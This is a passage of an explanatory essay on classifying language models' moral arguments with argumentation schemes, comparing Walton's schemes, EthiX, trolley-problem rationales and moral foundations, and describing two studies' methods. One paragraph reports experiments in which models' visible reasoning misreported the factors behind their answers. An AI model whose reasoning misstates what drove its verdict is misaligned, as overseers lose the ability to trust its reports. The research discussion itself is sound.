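# Classifying the moral arguments of language models with argumentation schemes

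## What argumentation schemes and critical questions are

An argumentation scheme is a recurring pattern of inference in which the premises support the conclusion provisionally but don't prove it. For example, "She is a doctor and she says the rash is harmless, so it is harmless" is an argument from expert opinion, and so is an argument that relies on an economist's view of a tax. Argumentation theorists, who study how people argue in conversation, law and politics, have catalogued dozens of these schemes. Each has a list of critical questions about the standard ways an argument of that kind can fail. Researchers have recently begun to apply the catalogue to language models. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas, had one of the models sort all the resulting arguments by scheme, and asked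 the models the matching critical questions.

Take a teacher who finds that a pupil on a scholarship has copied part of an essay. If she reports it, the pupil will lose the scholarship. A language model might advise her like this:

> The teacher should not report the pupil. A report would end the scholarship, and without it the pupil would probably have to leave the school. That is far too harsh a punishment for copying a few paragraphs. She can refuse to mark the essay and have the pupil rewrite it.

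The opening sentence is the argument's conclusion and also the model's verdict, meaning its choice on the dilemma. Two factual premises support it, that a report would end the scholarship and that losing the scholarship would probably end the pupil's time at the school. The next step is an evaluation that this outcome is bad and out of proportion to the offence. To get from "this would be bad" to "she should not do it", the reader has to supply an unstated premise that people should avoid acts with bad results. The closing suggestion about a second essay answers in advance the objection that she would be doing nothing at all.

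An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion, and most everyday arguments are enthymemes. *EthiX* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) gives an example from a debate on the death penalty. Someone writes that the penalty harms the families of victims as well as defendants, and leaves the reader to infer "so we should abolish it" from the topic. Anyone who wants to classify an argument has to fill such gaps first, and what they add can change the classification. The argument appeals to outcomes if the missing premise is "people should avoid acts with bad results", and to fairness if it is "a penalty should fit the offence".

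### Presumption and how to defeat it

In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion, and no later discovery can change that. Most arguments in the catalogue are defeasible, which means that new information can remove their support for the conclusion even if every premise stays true. Suppose the teacher learns that the school runs all essays through a plagiarism checker at the end of term and expels the pupils it catches. A report would still end the scholarship, and that would still be bad. But the argument no longer supports keeping quiet, because silence would now lead to expulsion, which is worse.

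On the standard account, as Godden and Walton (2007) describe it, an arguer who uses a scheme successfully creates a presumption in favour of the conclusion and shifts the burden of proof to the objector. The objector usually responds with critical questions. Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017) explain in *Argumentation Schemes* that these questions spell out the conditions under which the argument fails, and that a critic with no objection ready can use them to look for a weak point. In *Evaluating practical reasoning*, Walton distinguishes attacks on a premise, attacks on the link between premises and conclusion, and counter-arguments. A critic of the model's advice could attack a premise by denying that the pupil would have to leave, since a hardship fund might cover the fees. Or the critic could grant that she would have to leave but deny that this settles what the teacher ought to do. A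 counter-argument would start from a different consideration, perhaps what the teacher owes the pupils who wrote their own essays.

Asking a critical question does not always shift the burden of proof back. According to Macagno and colleagues, some questions defeat an argument as soon as someone asks them, while others have no effect until the questioner gives evidence. This difference became a problem when AI researchers tried to build critical questions into software. The answers to critical questions are also arguments, so they can be questioned too. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) therefore describes a scheme as introducing a sequence of exchanges, which Walton calls an "argumentation theme".

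### Where the catalogue comes from

The idea goes back to Aristotle, who set out *topoi* (literally "places") in the *Topics* and the *Rhetoric*. These are general principles from which a speaker can draw the premises of particular arguments. One of them is that if more of A is more of B, then A is B. For example, since a greater injustice is a greater evil, injustice is an evil. Cicero cut the list to 20 and separated arguments that draw on the subject itself from arguments that rely on an outside authority. Boethius reorganised Cicero's list and passed it on to the Middle Ages. Macagno and colleagues date the subject's decline to the Enlightenment, when deduction and the kind of induction that suits games of chance came to be seen as the only rational forms of inference. Interest returned in the twentieth century with *The New Rhetoric* (1958) by Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca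 and a dissertation by Arthur Hastings a few years later.

Most computational work starts from the list of schemes that the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton published in 1996, or from the longer list in *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), which he wrote with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. Macagno and colleagues put the longer list at more than sixty schemes, while *Argument Schemes and Argument Mining* puts it at ninety-six, depending on how subtypes are treated. Any claim that a model uses "only five schemes" therefore also depends on how schemes are counted. There are rival classifications too, including one with just three basic schemes.

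Walton and his co-authors collected arguments from newspapers, textbooks and everyday talk, grouped the similar ones and abstracted a pattern from each group. They did not derive their list of schemes from a theory of what makes a reason good. *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes* (2022) treats this bottom-up method as characteristic of the approach, along with a tendency to omit premises that other theories would require. A scheme label therefore identifies the pattern an argument follows but leaves open whether the argument is good.

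### Three schemes in full

The argument from expert opinion has two premises.

- Premise: E is an expert in a subject, and the claim A belongs to that subject.
- Premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

In the scholarship case, the argument might be that this teacher should report the copying because a specialist on academic misconduct holds that teachers should report every instance of it. The 2008 book lists six critical questions.

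1. How credible is E as an expert?
2. Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
3. What did E assert that implies A?
4. Is E personally reliable as a source?
5. Is A consistent with what other experts assert?
6. Does E's assertion rest on evidence?

The argument is weakest on the question about the field. The specialist may well know how often pupils copy again after a teacher lets them off. But whether a teacher owes it to the school to report a pupil who will lose her place as a result is a moral question, and it is far from clear who the experts on moral questions are. The specialist's exact words also matter, because advice for ordinary cases may not cover one with a scholarship at stake. *A classification system for argumentation schemes* (Walton and Macagno, 2015) treats argument from expert opinion as a special case of argument from position to know. In its example, a passer-by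 who knows the streets but is not an expert on them directs a stranger to City Hall. A colleague who taught the pupil last year is in a similar position to know whether the pupil has copied before.

The argument from consequences is shorter, and comes in a positive and a negative form.

- Premise: If A comes about, good (or bad) consequences will plausibly follow.
- Conclusion: A should (or should not) come about.

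The model's advice to the teacher has the negative form. The standard questions are how likely the consequences are, what evidence supports the prediction, and whether opposite consequences also deserve weight. The loss of the scholarship is certain in the case as described, but it is a guess that the pupil would then have to leave, and the model gives no evidence for it. Among the opposite consequences, classmates may conclude that copying is safe, and the pupil may copy again in an examination, where the penalty is heavier. The scheme does not specify which consequences are good. Macagno and colleagues take "good" to mean what the agent values, and so suggest treating arguments from consequences as a type of argument from values.

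Value-based practical reasoning makes the value explicit.

- Premise: I have a goal G.
- Premise: My values support G.
- Premise: Bringing about A is necessary, or sufficient, for me to bring about G.
- Conclusion: I should bring about A.

The teacher wants the pupil to learn to write honestly because she values education. A private talk and a second attempt at the essay will achieve this goal, so she should deal with the matter privately. Walton and Macagno class this scheme as a hybrid of plain practical reasoning, which goes from a goal to the means, and the argument from values, in which a value gives the agent a reason to adopt the goal. They also print a version from work in artificial intelligence that starts from the agent's circumstances. In those circumstances, the agent should perform an action that will bring about new circumstances, which will realise a goal and so promote a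 value. This version has sixteen critical questions.

Because the scheme contains practical reasoning, the five questions that Macagno and colleagues list for practical reasoning apply to it. The table adds two of the sixteen questions, the one about circumstances and the one about other values. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) uses both in its examples.

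| Critical question | In the scholarship case |
|---|---|
| Does the agent have other goals that conflict with this one? | The teacher also wants marks to reflect pupils' own work. |
| What other actions would achieve the goal? | She could give a formal warning, or report the copying and ask for leniency. |
| Which of them is the most efficient? | A talk takes an hour; a warning on file may have more effect. |
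| Is the action possible in practice? | The school may not let her set a second essay on her own authority. |
| What side effects would it have? | Classmates who know about the copying may stop trusting her. |
| Are the circumstances as the argument describes them? | The pupil may have done this before. |
| Does the action work against some other value? | Leniency may be unfair to candidates who narrowly missed the scholarship. |

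Value-based practical reasoning and the argument from consequences are similar. Any bad side effect a critic raises against the teacher's plan can become the premise of an argument from negative consequences. Macagno and colleagues report that assistants who label real texts sometimes struggle to choose among the schemes in this cluster, and they offer identification conditions to help. The value-based scheme requires the agent to justify the decision by values as well as by goals and circumstances. The model's advice to the teacher names neither a goal nor a value, so "consequences" is the better label. A generous reader could still find a value in "far too high a price", or an appeal to fairness, for which Hansen and Walton proposed a separate scheme in 2013. The distinction matters for studying models because Henselmans and colleagues found these two schemes more often than any others.

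Longer arguments usually combine several schemes. Macagno and colleagues analyze four sentences by William Hague, then British foreign secretary, on Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014. Hague classifies the intervention as a violation of sovereignty, appeals to the world's commitment to sovereignty, and warns of consequences. Each step uses a different scheme. Henselmans and colleagues label each text only with its most prominent scheme, which would capture just one of Hague's steps.

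### Scheme, value, moral theory and verdict

A scheme is a form of inference. A value is something an argument appeals to, such as honesty or a pupil's welfare, and the same form can take many values. The scholarship case allows at least these combinations:

| Argument | Scheme | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report would force the pupil out of the school, and that would be bad. | Consequences | The pupil's welfare | Do not report |
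| The teacher wants the pupil to learn honest work because she values education, and a private talk will achieve that. | Value-based practical reasoning | Education | Do not report |
| The teacher wants pupils to earn their marks because she values honesty, and only a report will secure that. | Value-based practical reasoning | Honesty | Report |
| The established rule is that teachers report copying, and this case is no exception. | Established rule | None stated | Report |

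The appeals to welfare and to education reach the same verdict through different schemes, so a benchmark that records only verdicts would count them as the same answer. The appeals to education and to honesty use the same scheme, but they invoke different values and reach different verdicts. Macagno and Walton (2018) note in *Practical Reasoning Arguments* that people can accept the same goal or proposal for different reasons, and they consider it a defect of the plain practical scheme that it hides differences in values.

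A moral theory, unlike an argumentation scheme, is a general account of what makes acts right. Consequentialism holds that only outcomes do, while deontological theories hold that some duties bind whatever the outcome. Using an argument from consequences is not a sign of consequentialism. Someone who believes in strict duties can still point out that a report would wreck a pupil's education, and a consequentialist can defend the reporting rule on the ground that schools with firm rules do better. The value-based scheme is also neutral between moral theories. In a sample dialogue on abortion, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues have a speaker argue for a ban from the right to life, and they analyse the argument as a variant of the value-based scheme with a right in place of the value. When the speakers cannot settle the clash between that right and a woman's right to choose, they move on to studies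 of how legal abortion affects poverty, and the same family of schemes covers both stages of the dialogue.

### How models are trained, and where their arguments appear

A language model acquires its habits of argument in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text, and so picks up the ways people argue in writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example answers written by people or other models. In preference optimisation, people or models rate alternative answers, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The score can come from a check on a mathematical answer or from a second model trained to predict human ratings, in which case reinforcement learning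 is also a form of preference optimisation. Any of these stages could favour some schemes over others. For example, raters who like to see concern for everyone involved might reward talk of values over an appeal to a rule. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) attributes models' tendency towards familiar continuations to a combination of the frequencies of the training text, instruction tuning (a form of supervised fine-tuning) and preference optimisation. Its larger thesis, that language models do not reason at all, is contentious, but the classification of arguments does not depend on it.

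Many current models write a long text, the reasoning trace, before they answer. Some put it in a separate channel, and others produce it as visible step-by-step prose. The justification is the text that defends the verdict to the reader. In the scholarship case, a model might start its trace with the school's rule on copying, look for an exception and settle on leniency, but mention only what the pupil stands to lose in its justification. There is poor evidence that the trace gives the real reason for a verdict and the justification hides it. Chang and Chang cite experiments in which visible reasoning misreported the factors behind an answer, and others in which the answer stayed the same after experimenters cut or corrupted the reasoning. Outsiders often cannot see the trace. Among the models that Henselmans and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned its trace in encrypted form, and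 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only a summary. Where both texts are readable, a researcher can label each by scheme without first deciding which of them, if either, produced the verdict.

Labels from hundreds of dilemmas show a model's repertoire, meaning the schemes it uses and the share of each. If a few schemes make up nearly all of a model's arguments, training could be the cause. The dilemmas could also be the cause, because nearly all of them ask what someone should do. That question invites practical reasoning from anybody, and Walton regarded ethical argument as a kind of goal-directed practical reasoning. People also use some schemes much more than others. Walton and Macagno describe work by Feng and Hirst (2011) on a collection of about 660 arguments from sources such as newspapers and court cases. Five of the 65 schemes used in that collection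 accounted for 61% of all occurrences.

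## Choosing the categories

Whether a model appears to rely on a handful of argument types depends partly on how those types are defined. Suppose a model has written 100 arguments about what people should do. Forty point to the good results of an act, 30 to the bad results, 20 to a value and 10 to an established rule. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues have separate classes for positive and negative consequences in EthiX, their dataset of ethical debates, so their largest class would contain 40 of the arguments. Henselmans and colleagues treat argument from consequences as one scheme, so their largest class would contain 70. The same 100 arguments would make the model look much more reliant on one type under the second classification.

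Researchers also have to choose whether to use schemes at all. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts models' reasoning about trolley problems into sixteen "rationales", such as saving the most lives or treating everyone as equals. The table lists two of psychology's older classifications of moral reasons alongside the main systems of schemes.

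| System | What counts as a category | Number | Origin of the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walton's full list | A form of inference | 60 to 96, depending on how one counts | Everyday arguments, grouped by similarity |
| Henselmans and colleagues | A Walton scheme | 13, with about 45 more as fallback | The authors' advance choice for moral deliberation |
| Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues | A Walton scheme | 8 | The most frequent schemes in 22 online debates |
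| Periodic table of arguments | A combination of three formal properties | 36 | Theory |
| Pragma-dialectics | A relation between premise and conclusion | 3 | Theory |
| Samway and colleagues | A moral consideration | 16 | About 100 model responses |
| Kohlberg's stages | A level of moral reasoning | 6 | Interviews about dilemmas |
| Moral foundations | A moral concern | 5 | Moral psychology |

### Lists of schemes

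Walton's full list is attractive mainly because it comes from human arguments. A researcher who uses it can notice, for example, that a model never argues from commitment, which means holding people to what they have already committed themselves to. But most of the categories stay nearly empty. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues worked with 60 schemes and found 45 of them in their debates, but nearly half of those occurred fewer than ten times. The categories also overlap. An argument from danger is an argument from negative consequences in which the consequence is a danger. One contribution to the abortion debate used the war on drugs to show that prohibition fails, which fits both argument from example and argument from analogy.

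EthiX avoids the empty categories by keeping only schemes with about fifty arguments or more. Eight remain: example, values, positive consequences, negative consequences, cause to effect, expert opinion, alternatives and analogy. This cutoff makes sense for a dataset meant to train classifiers, because a classifier learns little from four examples. It is less suitable for measuring a model's repertoire, because the rare schemes would make a repertoire broad. The eight also include no form of practical reasoning, so a count that uses the EthiX classes cannot show value-based practical reasoning, the scheme Henselmans and colleagues found most often. Most such arguments would be counted under values or positive consequences instead.

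Henselmans and colleagues chose their thirteen schemes before any labelling. Two rely on what other people think (expert opinion and popular opinion) and two on other cases (example and analogy). Two more, established rule and exceptional case, concern rules. The other seven are practical inference, value-based practical reasoning, values, consequences, slippery slope, need for help and distress. The model judge receives the premises, conclusion and critical questions of each scheme, and uses the fallback list only if none of the thirteen fits. A fallback scheme may have no critical questions with which to test the argument.

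The selection favors arguments that go, more or less directly, from something good or bad to what someone should do, as all of the last seven schemes do. For example, a slippery slope argument predicts a chain of consequences, and an argument from distress recommends an act because it would relieve someone's distress. Only the two schemes about rules cover duties, and promises, rights and fairness have no scheme of their own. The judge has to try the thirteen schemes before any fallback scheme, so it will probably put an appeal to a right under values or established rule even if a fallback scheme would fit better.

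Two other systems start from theory. Pragma-dialectics, a school of argumentation theory founded in Amsterdam by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, distinguishes three basic relations between a premise and a conclusion. In the scholarship case, "a report would end her schooling, so don't report her" relies on a causal relation. "Last year's pupil got a warning, so this one should too" relies on a comparison. "Copying is a form of dishonesty, so the teacher should report it" relies on what is characteristic of copying, which pragma-dialecticians call a symptomatic relation. Coders can easily remember three categories. But arguments from consequences, slippery slope arguments and most practical reasoning all count as causal, so nearly everything that models write about dilemmas might get the same label.

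Jean Wagemans's periodic table of arguments sorts arguments by three properties. The first is whether the premise and conclusion share a subject or a predicate. The second is whether the argument is first-order, meaning that it concerns the matter itself, or second-order, meaning that it supports a claim by pointing to something like its source. The third is whether the premise and conclusion are each statements of fact, value or policy. "The teacher should not report the pupil, because a report would end her schooling" is a first-order argument about one subject, a report, with a factual premise and a policy conclusion. Changing the premise to "because a report would be cruel" would make it a statement of value and change the label, though a coder with Walton's list might well call both versions arguments from consequences. The distinction between first-order and second-order arguments also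 helps explain why arguments from expert opinion are hard to classify. They are second-order, but Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that "We should wear masks because WHO says so" also hints at a first-order argument that masks do good. The periodic table leaves out moral content, so an appeal to kindness and an appeal to honesty can have the same label.

### Categories that are not schemes

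Samway and colleagues chose categories that describe the content of an argument. In their dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it can save only one of two groups. After reading about 100 responses from various models, they listed eight consequentialist rationales: saving the most lives, the longest remaining lives, the people with the most dependents, the strong, and those who offer the most hope, inspiration, future contribution or past contribution. The eight deontological rationales are egalitarianism, picking at random, appeal to law, animal rights, retributive justice, favouring humans, saving the vulnerable and saving the underprivileged. They allow several labels per text, whereas Henselmans and colleagues allow only one scheme.

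This list is finer than any list of schemes in one respect. "Save the five" and "save the child, who has longer to live" are both arguments from consequences, but they can lead to opposite choices, and Samway and colleagues count them separately. However, the rationales fit little besides trolley problems. "Save the strong", for example, can't be used to classify an argument about a copied essay. The list also contains only reasons found in the models' responses, so it can't be used to identify reasons the models never give.

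The division into two moral theories is more doubtful than the rationales themselves. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some rationales could belong to either theory depending on context, and that by consequentialism they often mean only act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own results. Past contribution is an odd fit for consequentialism, since saving someone for what they have already done sounds more like reward than concern for outcomes. Egalitarianism is also hard to place, because models that appealed to it more often also tended to save the larger group more often, as a consequentialist would recommend.

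These choices affect the paper's main measure, the consequence-duty gap (CDGAP), which is the share of consequentialist rationales minus the share of deontological ones. It runs from -1 to +1, and its average was 0.052 for reasoning written before the decision. Reclassifying a type of rationale that made up 3% of the total from consequentialist to deontological would lower the gap by 0.06, making it slightly negative. A gap this close to zero is therefore weak evidence of which theory the models favour, though a large difference between two models could still be meaningful.

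The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg sorted people's moral reasons into six stages, ranked by how developed he thought they were, and researchers have since applied these stages to language models. The lowest stage is about avoiding punishment, the middle ones about approval and social order, and the highest about universal principles. "The teacher should report the copying, or she will be in trouble herself" belongs at the first stage, while "The teacher should report it, because a school cannot work if staff ignore its rules" belongs at the fourth. Both are arguments from consequences, so a scheme label would not distinguish them. But anyone who uses the stages also accepts Kohlberg's contested moral view that a principle is a more mature reason than loyalty to a friend.

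Moral foundations theory makes no such ranking. It describes moral intuitions in terms of five concerns, each with its opposite: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. A coder can use these to distinguish an argument about a pupil's suffering from one about respect for the school, whatever form the arguments take. But the label does not show how the argument leads from the concern to the verdict, or even which verdict it supports. For example, "Copying is cheating, so report her" and "a report would be unfair to a poor pupil, so don't" both come under fairness.

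### Where a fairness appeal goes

Fairness is a good test of these systems, because it is one of the commonest moral ideas and yet has no scheme among the thirteen. Consider this argument:

> The teacher should report the pupil. She has already reported two others for copying this term, and it would be unfair to them to let this one off because of her scholarship.

A coder with the thirteen schemes could label the argument about the teacher in at least four ways, depending on which unstated premise they supply. It is an argument from values if the premise is that fairness is a value and gives the teacher a reason to act. It is value-based practical reasoning if the premise is that she has the goal of treating her pupils alike and that only a report will achieve it. It is an argument from established rule if the earlier reports show that there is a rule, and an argument from analogy if they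 show only what was right in two similar cases.

| System | Likely label | What the label omits |
|---|---|---|
| The thirteen schemes | Values, value-based practical reasoning, established rule or analogy | That the argument is about fairness |
| The eight EthiX classes | Values or analogy | The comparison with the other pupils, or the value |
| The sixteen rationales | Egalitarianism, so deontological | That equal treatment here means a penalty |
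| Moral foundations | Fairness | The form of the argument and its verdict |

A study that uses the thirteen schemes will therefore spread a model's fairness appeals over several labels, and nobody will be able to count them.

Walton found such a gap himself. During the 2011 provincial election in Ontario, Hans Hansen and Walton had a team of students and professors collect more than 250 arguments by politicians. They labelled them with 14 schemes and a "can't classify" class, according to Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues. Walton (2014), in *Baseballs and Arguments from Fairness*, reports that twelve of the arguments appealed to fairness, which none of the existing schemes covered. In one of them, a party leader defended compulsory work for prisoners by saying that other people in Ontario also do an honest day's work. Walton gives a simple scheme (the act is fair to both parties, so it should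 go ahead) and a longer one that includes what makes the act fair. The negative form of the longer scheme fits the scholarship case.

- Premise: The three pupils are of the same kind.
- Premise: Letting this one off treats them unequally.
- Premise: If it treats them unequally, it is unfair.
- Interim conclusion: Letting this one off is unfair.
- Premise: If it is unfair, the teacher should not do it.
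- Conclusion: The teacher should not let this one off.

The critical questions are in what respects the parties are equal, in what respects they differ, whether special circumstances justify different treatment, and whether there are reasons for some alternative. The argument is weakest on these points. All three pupils copied, but the other two may have lost a mark from a report, while this one would lose her place at the school. Walton adopts Chaïm Perelman's idea that everyone agrees on equal treatment for people in the same essential category, and that people disagree about which category matters. Someone who compares the pupils by offence will want a report, but someone who compares them by how much they would lose can use the same scheme to argue for leniency.

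The questions for value-based practical reasoning cover this point only indirectly, if the questioner asks whether a report would work against some other value. The choice of label therefore affects the later test as well as the count. Walton classes argument from fairness as a type of argument from values, so coders without a fairness scheme have some reason to prefer "values", but they would still lose the questions about who is equal to whom.

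### Schemes for separate moral theories

Nancy Green, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina Greensboro, thinks that moral arguments need schemes of their own. In the journal *Argument and Computation*, Green (2024), in *An analysis of some ethical argumentation about genetically modified food*, takes apart a magazine article that defends genetically modified crops and derives a set of "Risk-Benefit" schemes for utilitarian arguments. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism on which the right act is the one with the best balance of good over bad. This is the version for an act that is permissible:

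- Premise: The act has expected benefits, each with a magnitude and a probability.
- Premise: It has expected harms, each with a magnitude and a probability.
- Premise: The benefits outweigh the harms.
- Premise: No other available act has a better balance.
- Conclusion: The act is morally permissible.

An act is forbidden if its harms outweigh its benefits and some other available act has a better balance. For an obligatory act, the harms of not doing it also count. Green takes one simple way to compare harms and benefits from the philosopher Paul Thompson, which is to multiply each magnitude by its probability. Suppose the teacher rates the loss of the pupil's school place at 50 and thinks a report has a 60% chance of causing it. She rates the deterrent effect on other pupils at 20, with a 50% chance. The expected harm is then 30 and the expected benefit 10. If a private talk would do better,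 the report is forbidden under the scheme. Thompson adds that a risk that passes this test can still be unreasonable if the possible harm is horrific, and Green turns this into a critical question. Other critical questions concern consent and whether the benefits and risks are fairly distributed.

Green finds the schemes for practical reasoning and argument from consequences too general for three reasons. Their conclusion is that someone "should" act, which can mean that the act is sensible, permissible or obligatory. They do not require the arguer to say how large or how likely a consequence is. Each goal and each bad result also needs a separate argument, although a utilitarian has to add them all up. Green grants that an analyst could build a utilitarian argument from several general schemes, but the analyst would then have to supply the utilitarian parts by hand.

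Green has also written schemes for deontological arguments, with premises about duties, rights and justice. In the simplest, someone has a duty not to do something, and the proposed act amounts to doing it, so the act is forbidden. Critics can ask whether the case is exceptional, whether a more important duty or right applies, and whether the act amounts to what the duty forbids. One of these schemes covers distributive justice, so fairness is a kind of argument in this set, while in the utilitarian set it is an objection. In *Virtue Ethics Arguments*, Green begins to add schemes for arguments from character, such as "a compassionate teacher would not report her". The thirteen again have no obvious place for these arguments.

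Green's schemes appeal to someone studying models because they tie each label to a moral theory without the guesswork in the consequence-duty gap. But models' arguments, like people's, rarely include enough detail to fit these schemes. The advice to spare the pupil mentions one bad outcome, with no probabilities and no claim that leniency is the best available act, so a coder who labels it utilitarian is supplying most of the theory. A strict coder would use a Risk-Benefit scheme only where the text itself weighs benefits against harms, and leave the rest under consequences. The share of texts that do this weighing would be a useful finding in itself.

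### Whether value-based practical reasoning fits everything

Henselmans and colleagues labelled roughly 70% of the texts as value-based practical reasoning. One objection is that this scheme fits almost any moral argument, so we learn little about models from how often it appears. A coder could stretch it to cover any reason for an act by calling whatever the reason mentions a goal and whatever makes it matter a value. The argument that a report would force the pupil out of school would then have the goal of keeping her in school and the value of welfare. The argument from the reporting rule would have the goal of upholding the rule and the value of order.

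Walton's view of ethical argument as practical reasoning, which Henselmans and colleagues cite, does not answer the objection. If the list is based on a theory that moral argument is practical reasoning, we would expect a large share of any writer's moral arguments, human or not, to be classified as practical reasoning.

The scheme fits some arguments less well than others, most clearly those that appeal to a duty. Suppose the head asks the teacher whether anyone has copied, and she decides to tell him because it is wrong to lie. A coder could say that her goal is honesty and that telling the truth is the means, but someone who thinks lying is wrong does not usually aim to reduce the number of lies in the world. If she did, she would tell one lie to prevent five. One of the scheme's critical questions, whether telling the truth is the most efficient way to bring about honesty, therefore makes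 little sense here. Better questions would be whether keeping quiet would count as lying and whether she owes the pupil confidentiality.

The critical questions also provide the best reply to the objection. Even if most arguments have the same label, the questions can separate the good ones from the bad, because the judge rewrites them to fit the people and stakes in each dilemma. If an argument recommends a private talk for the sake of education, the question is why the pupil would learn anything from it, and if it recommends a report for the sake of honest marks, the question is whether a report would make anyone else more honest. Henselmans and colleagues found that arguments of this type were no harder to defend than others, although the scheme has the most critical questions, and that average scores were similar across schemes.

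A broad label need not make the test of the arguments invalid. But similar scores across schemes do not show that the label is informative, because the scores would also be similar if the choice of scheme hardly mattered. A researcher could check this by applying the critical questions for value-based practical reasoning to arguments with other labels and seeing whether the scores change.

A better remedy for the count of schemes is to record separately the value each argument appeals to. Suppose 70 of a model's 100 arguments are value-based practical reasoning. If 65 of the 70 appeal to someone's welfare, the model does have a narrow range. But if the 70 are spread over welfare, honesty, education, loyalty and privacy, the single scheme label hides much of their variety.

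Kobbe (2023), in *Automatic Generation of Structured Explanations for Arguments from Consequences*, makes a similar separation for a different purpose. Two of Kobbe's examples are arguments about banning private motor traffic. One is that a ban would reduce fine dust in cities, and the other is that it would restrict freedom of movement. Both are arguments from consequences, but they support opposite conclusions. Kobbe therefore explains separately why an act would have an effect and why that effect is good or bad, and uses moral foundations for the second explanation.

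A second label has drawbacks. The five foundations don't cover education, and a longer list of values would raise the same problems as a longer list of schemes. Thirteen schemes and five foundations also make 65 combinations, so 200 texts from one model would average only about three per combination. It is probably better to report the two sets of labels side by side, and to look at combinations only for the most common schemes.

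### Criteria for choosing

The choice of categories should depend mostly on the purpose of the study. If the next step is to question the models about their arguments, the categories need critical questions, so they should be schemes, preferably without any fallback schemes that lack such questions. If the aim is to find out whether models favour outcomes or duties, the rationales of Samway and colleagues are more suitable, at least for trolley problems, provided the researchers also report the result with the doubtful rationales counted on the other side. For everyday dilemmas like the scholarship case, a reasonable choice would be the thirteen schemes plus fairness and commitment, with the value as a separate label.

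Researchers should not draw their list of categories only from the texts they plan to analyze, because they would then be unable to find out which kinds of argument those texts lack. The list should include a "none of these" class, and the researchers should report how large that class is. Hansen and Walton would have had a harder time finding the fairness scheme if they had forced every argument into an existing scheme.

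Coders also need a rule for arguments that fit more than one scheme. One option is to choose the most specific scheme whose main premises are stated in the text. Value-based practical reasoning would then apply only where a text gives both a goal and a value, and the advice to spare the pupil would stay under consequences. A study that uses this rule will probably report less value-based practical reasoning than one that lets coders infer unstated goals, so the published method should state the rule.

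Researchers can relabel a sample with a second classification system, or merge or split a few categories, to see which findings hold. For example, they could treat positive and negative consequences as one category or two, and label fairness with or without its own category. If one model has a narrower repertoire than another under every version, the difference is unlikely to come from the list. Researchers could also label human answers to the same dilemmas in the same way, to check whether the models are narrow or the list makes everyone look narrow.

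## Getting models to produce moral arguments

If a researcher presents the scholarship case to a model by asking "I'm the teacher, what should I do?", the model will probably talk about what the teacher wants for the pupil and how to achieve it. If the question is "Should schools take scholarships away from pupils who copy?", the model is more likely to bring up deterrence, the experience of other schools and perhaps an expert. Anyone who saw only one set of answers would misjudge the range of arguments the model can make. The two studies that supply most of the evidence on models' moral arguments asked very different questions, so each study's results depend on the details of its questions.

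### The two main studies

Henselmans and colleagues took their dilemmas from MoralChoice, a survey for language models that Scherrer, Shi and colleagues describe in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). It contains 680 "high-ambiguity" scenarios, each with two possible actions, neither clearly better. In one, your best friend at work has won a promotion by taking credit for a colleague's work, and you can tell the colleague or keep quiet. Scherrer and colleagues wrote ten scenarios by hand for each of the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill". They then had an OpenAI model generate about 2,000 similar scenarios and kept 680 after removing duplicates and incoherent ones.

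Henselmans and colleagues excluded scenarios that providers' content filters consistently blocked, then drew 200 of the rest at random. They left out each scenario's two listed actions so that a model could give any verdict, including a compromise or a conditional answer. Each model answered each dilemma once, and the researchers kept the reasoning and the justification as separate texts.

The study obtained reasoning differently depending on whether a model has a separate reasoning channel. Seven of the nine do: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. The study prompted the other two, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, to think step by step in visible text and then mark their answer, and it counted everything before the answer as reasoning. Llama often left its answer unmarked, in which case the software treated the whole response as reasoning.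 Because of these differences, the study reports the two groups side by side and does not rank them together.

The researchers collected 1,800 justifications but only 1,600 reasoning texts, because GPT-5.4's reasoning is encrypted. Four hundred of the reasoning texts are the providers' summaries for Claude and Gemini, and another 400 are the visible reasoning of Mistral and Llama. Only the remaining 800 come directly from a reasoning channel, and all four models that produced them are from Chinese developers. A summary can drop or reword an argument, so its scheme label may reflect the summary more than the reasoning. The seven models with a reasoning channel also ran on a low reasoning setting, and might raise other considerations if they had longer to think.

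Samway and colleagues modelled their 640 trolley problems on the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that collected over 40 million human choices about whom a self-driving car should save. Each problem presents two groups of one to five people who differ in age, gender, social status or fitness, such as four boys and four elderly men, or two homeless people and two executives. The model must choose A or B.

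In one version of the prompt, the model fills in a "Scratchpad" with its reasoning and then gives its decision. In the other, the decision comes first. When Samway and colleagues only swapped the two headings, most models still wrote the scratchpad first, so the researchers renamed it "Reasoning" in the second version. The two versions differ in that heading as well as in their order. The researchers asked six models with readable reasoning traces for only a decision.

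| Setting | Henselmans and colleagues | Samway and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What to do in a personal dilemma | Which group a car should save |
| Verdict | Open | A or B |
| Dilemmas | 200 | 640 |
| Answers per dilemma | One | Five in each order (three for a few models) |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | 0.2 | 1.0 for most models |
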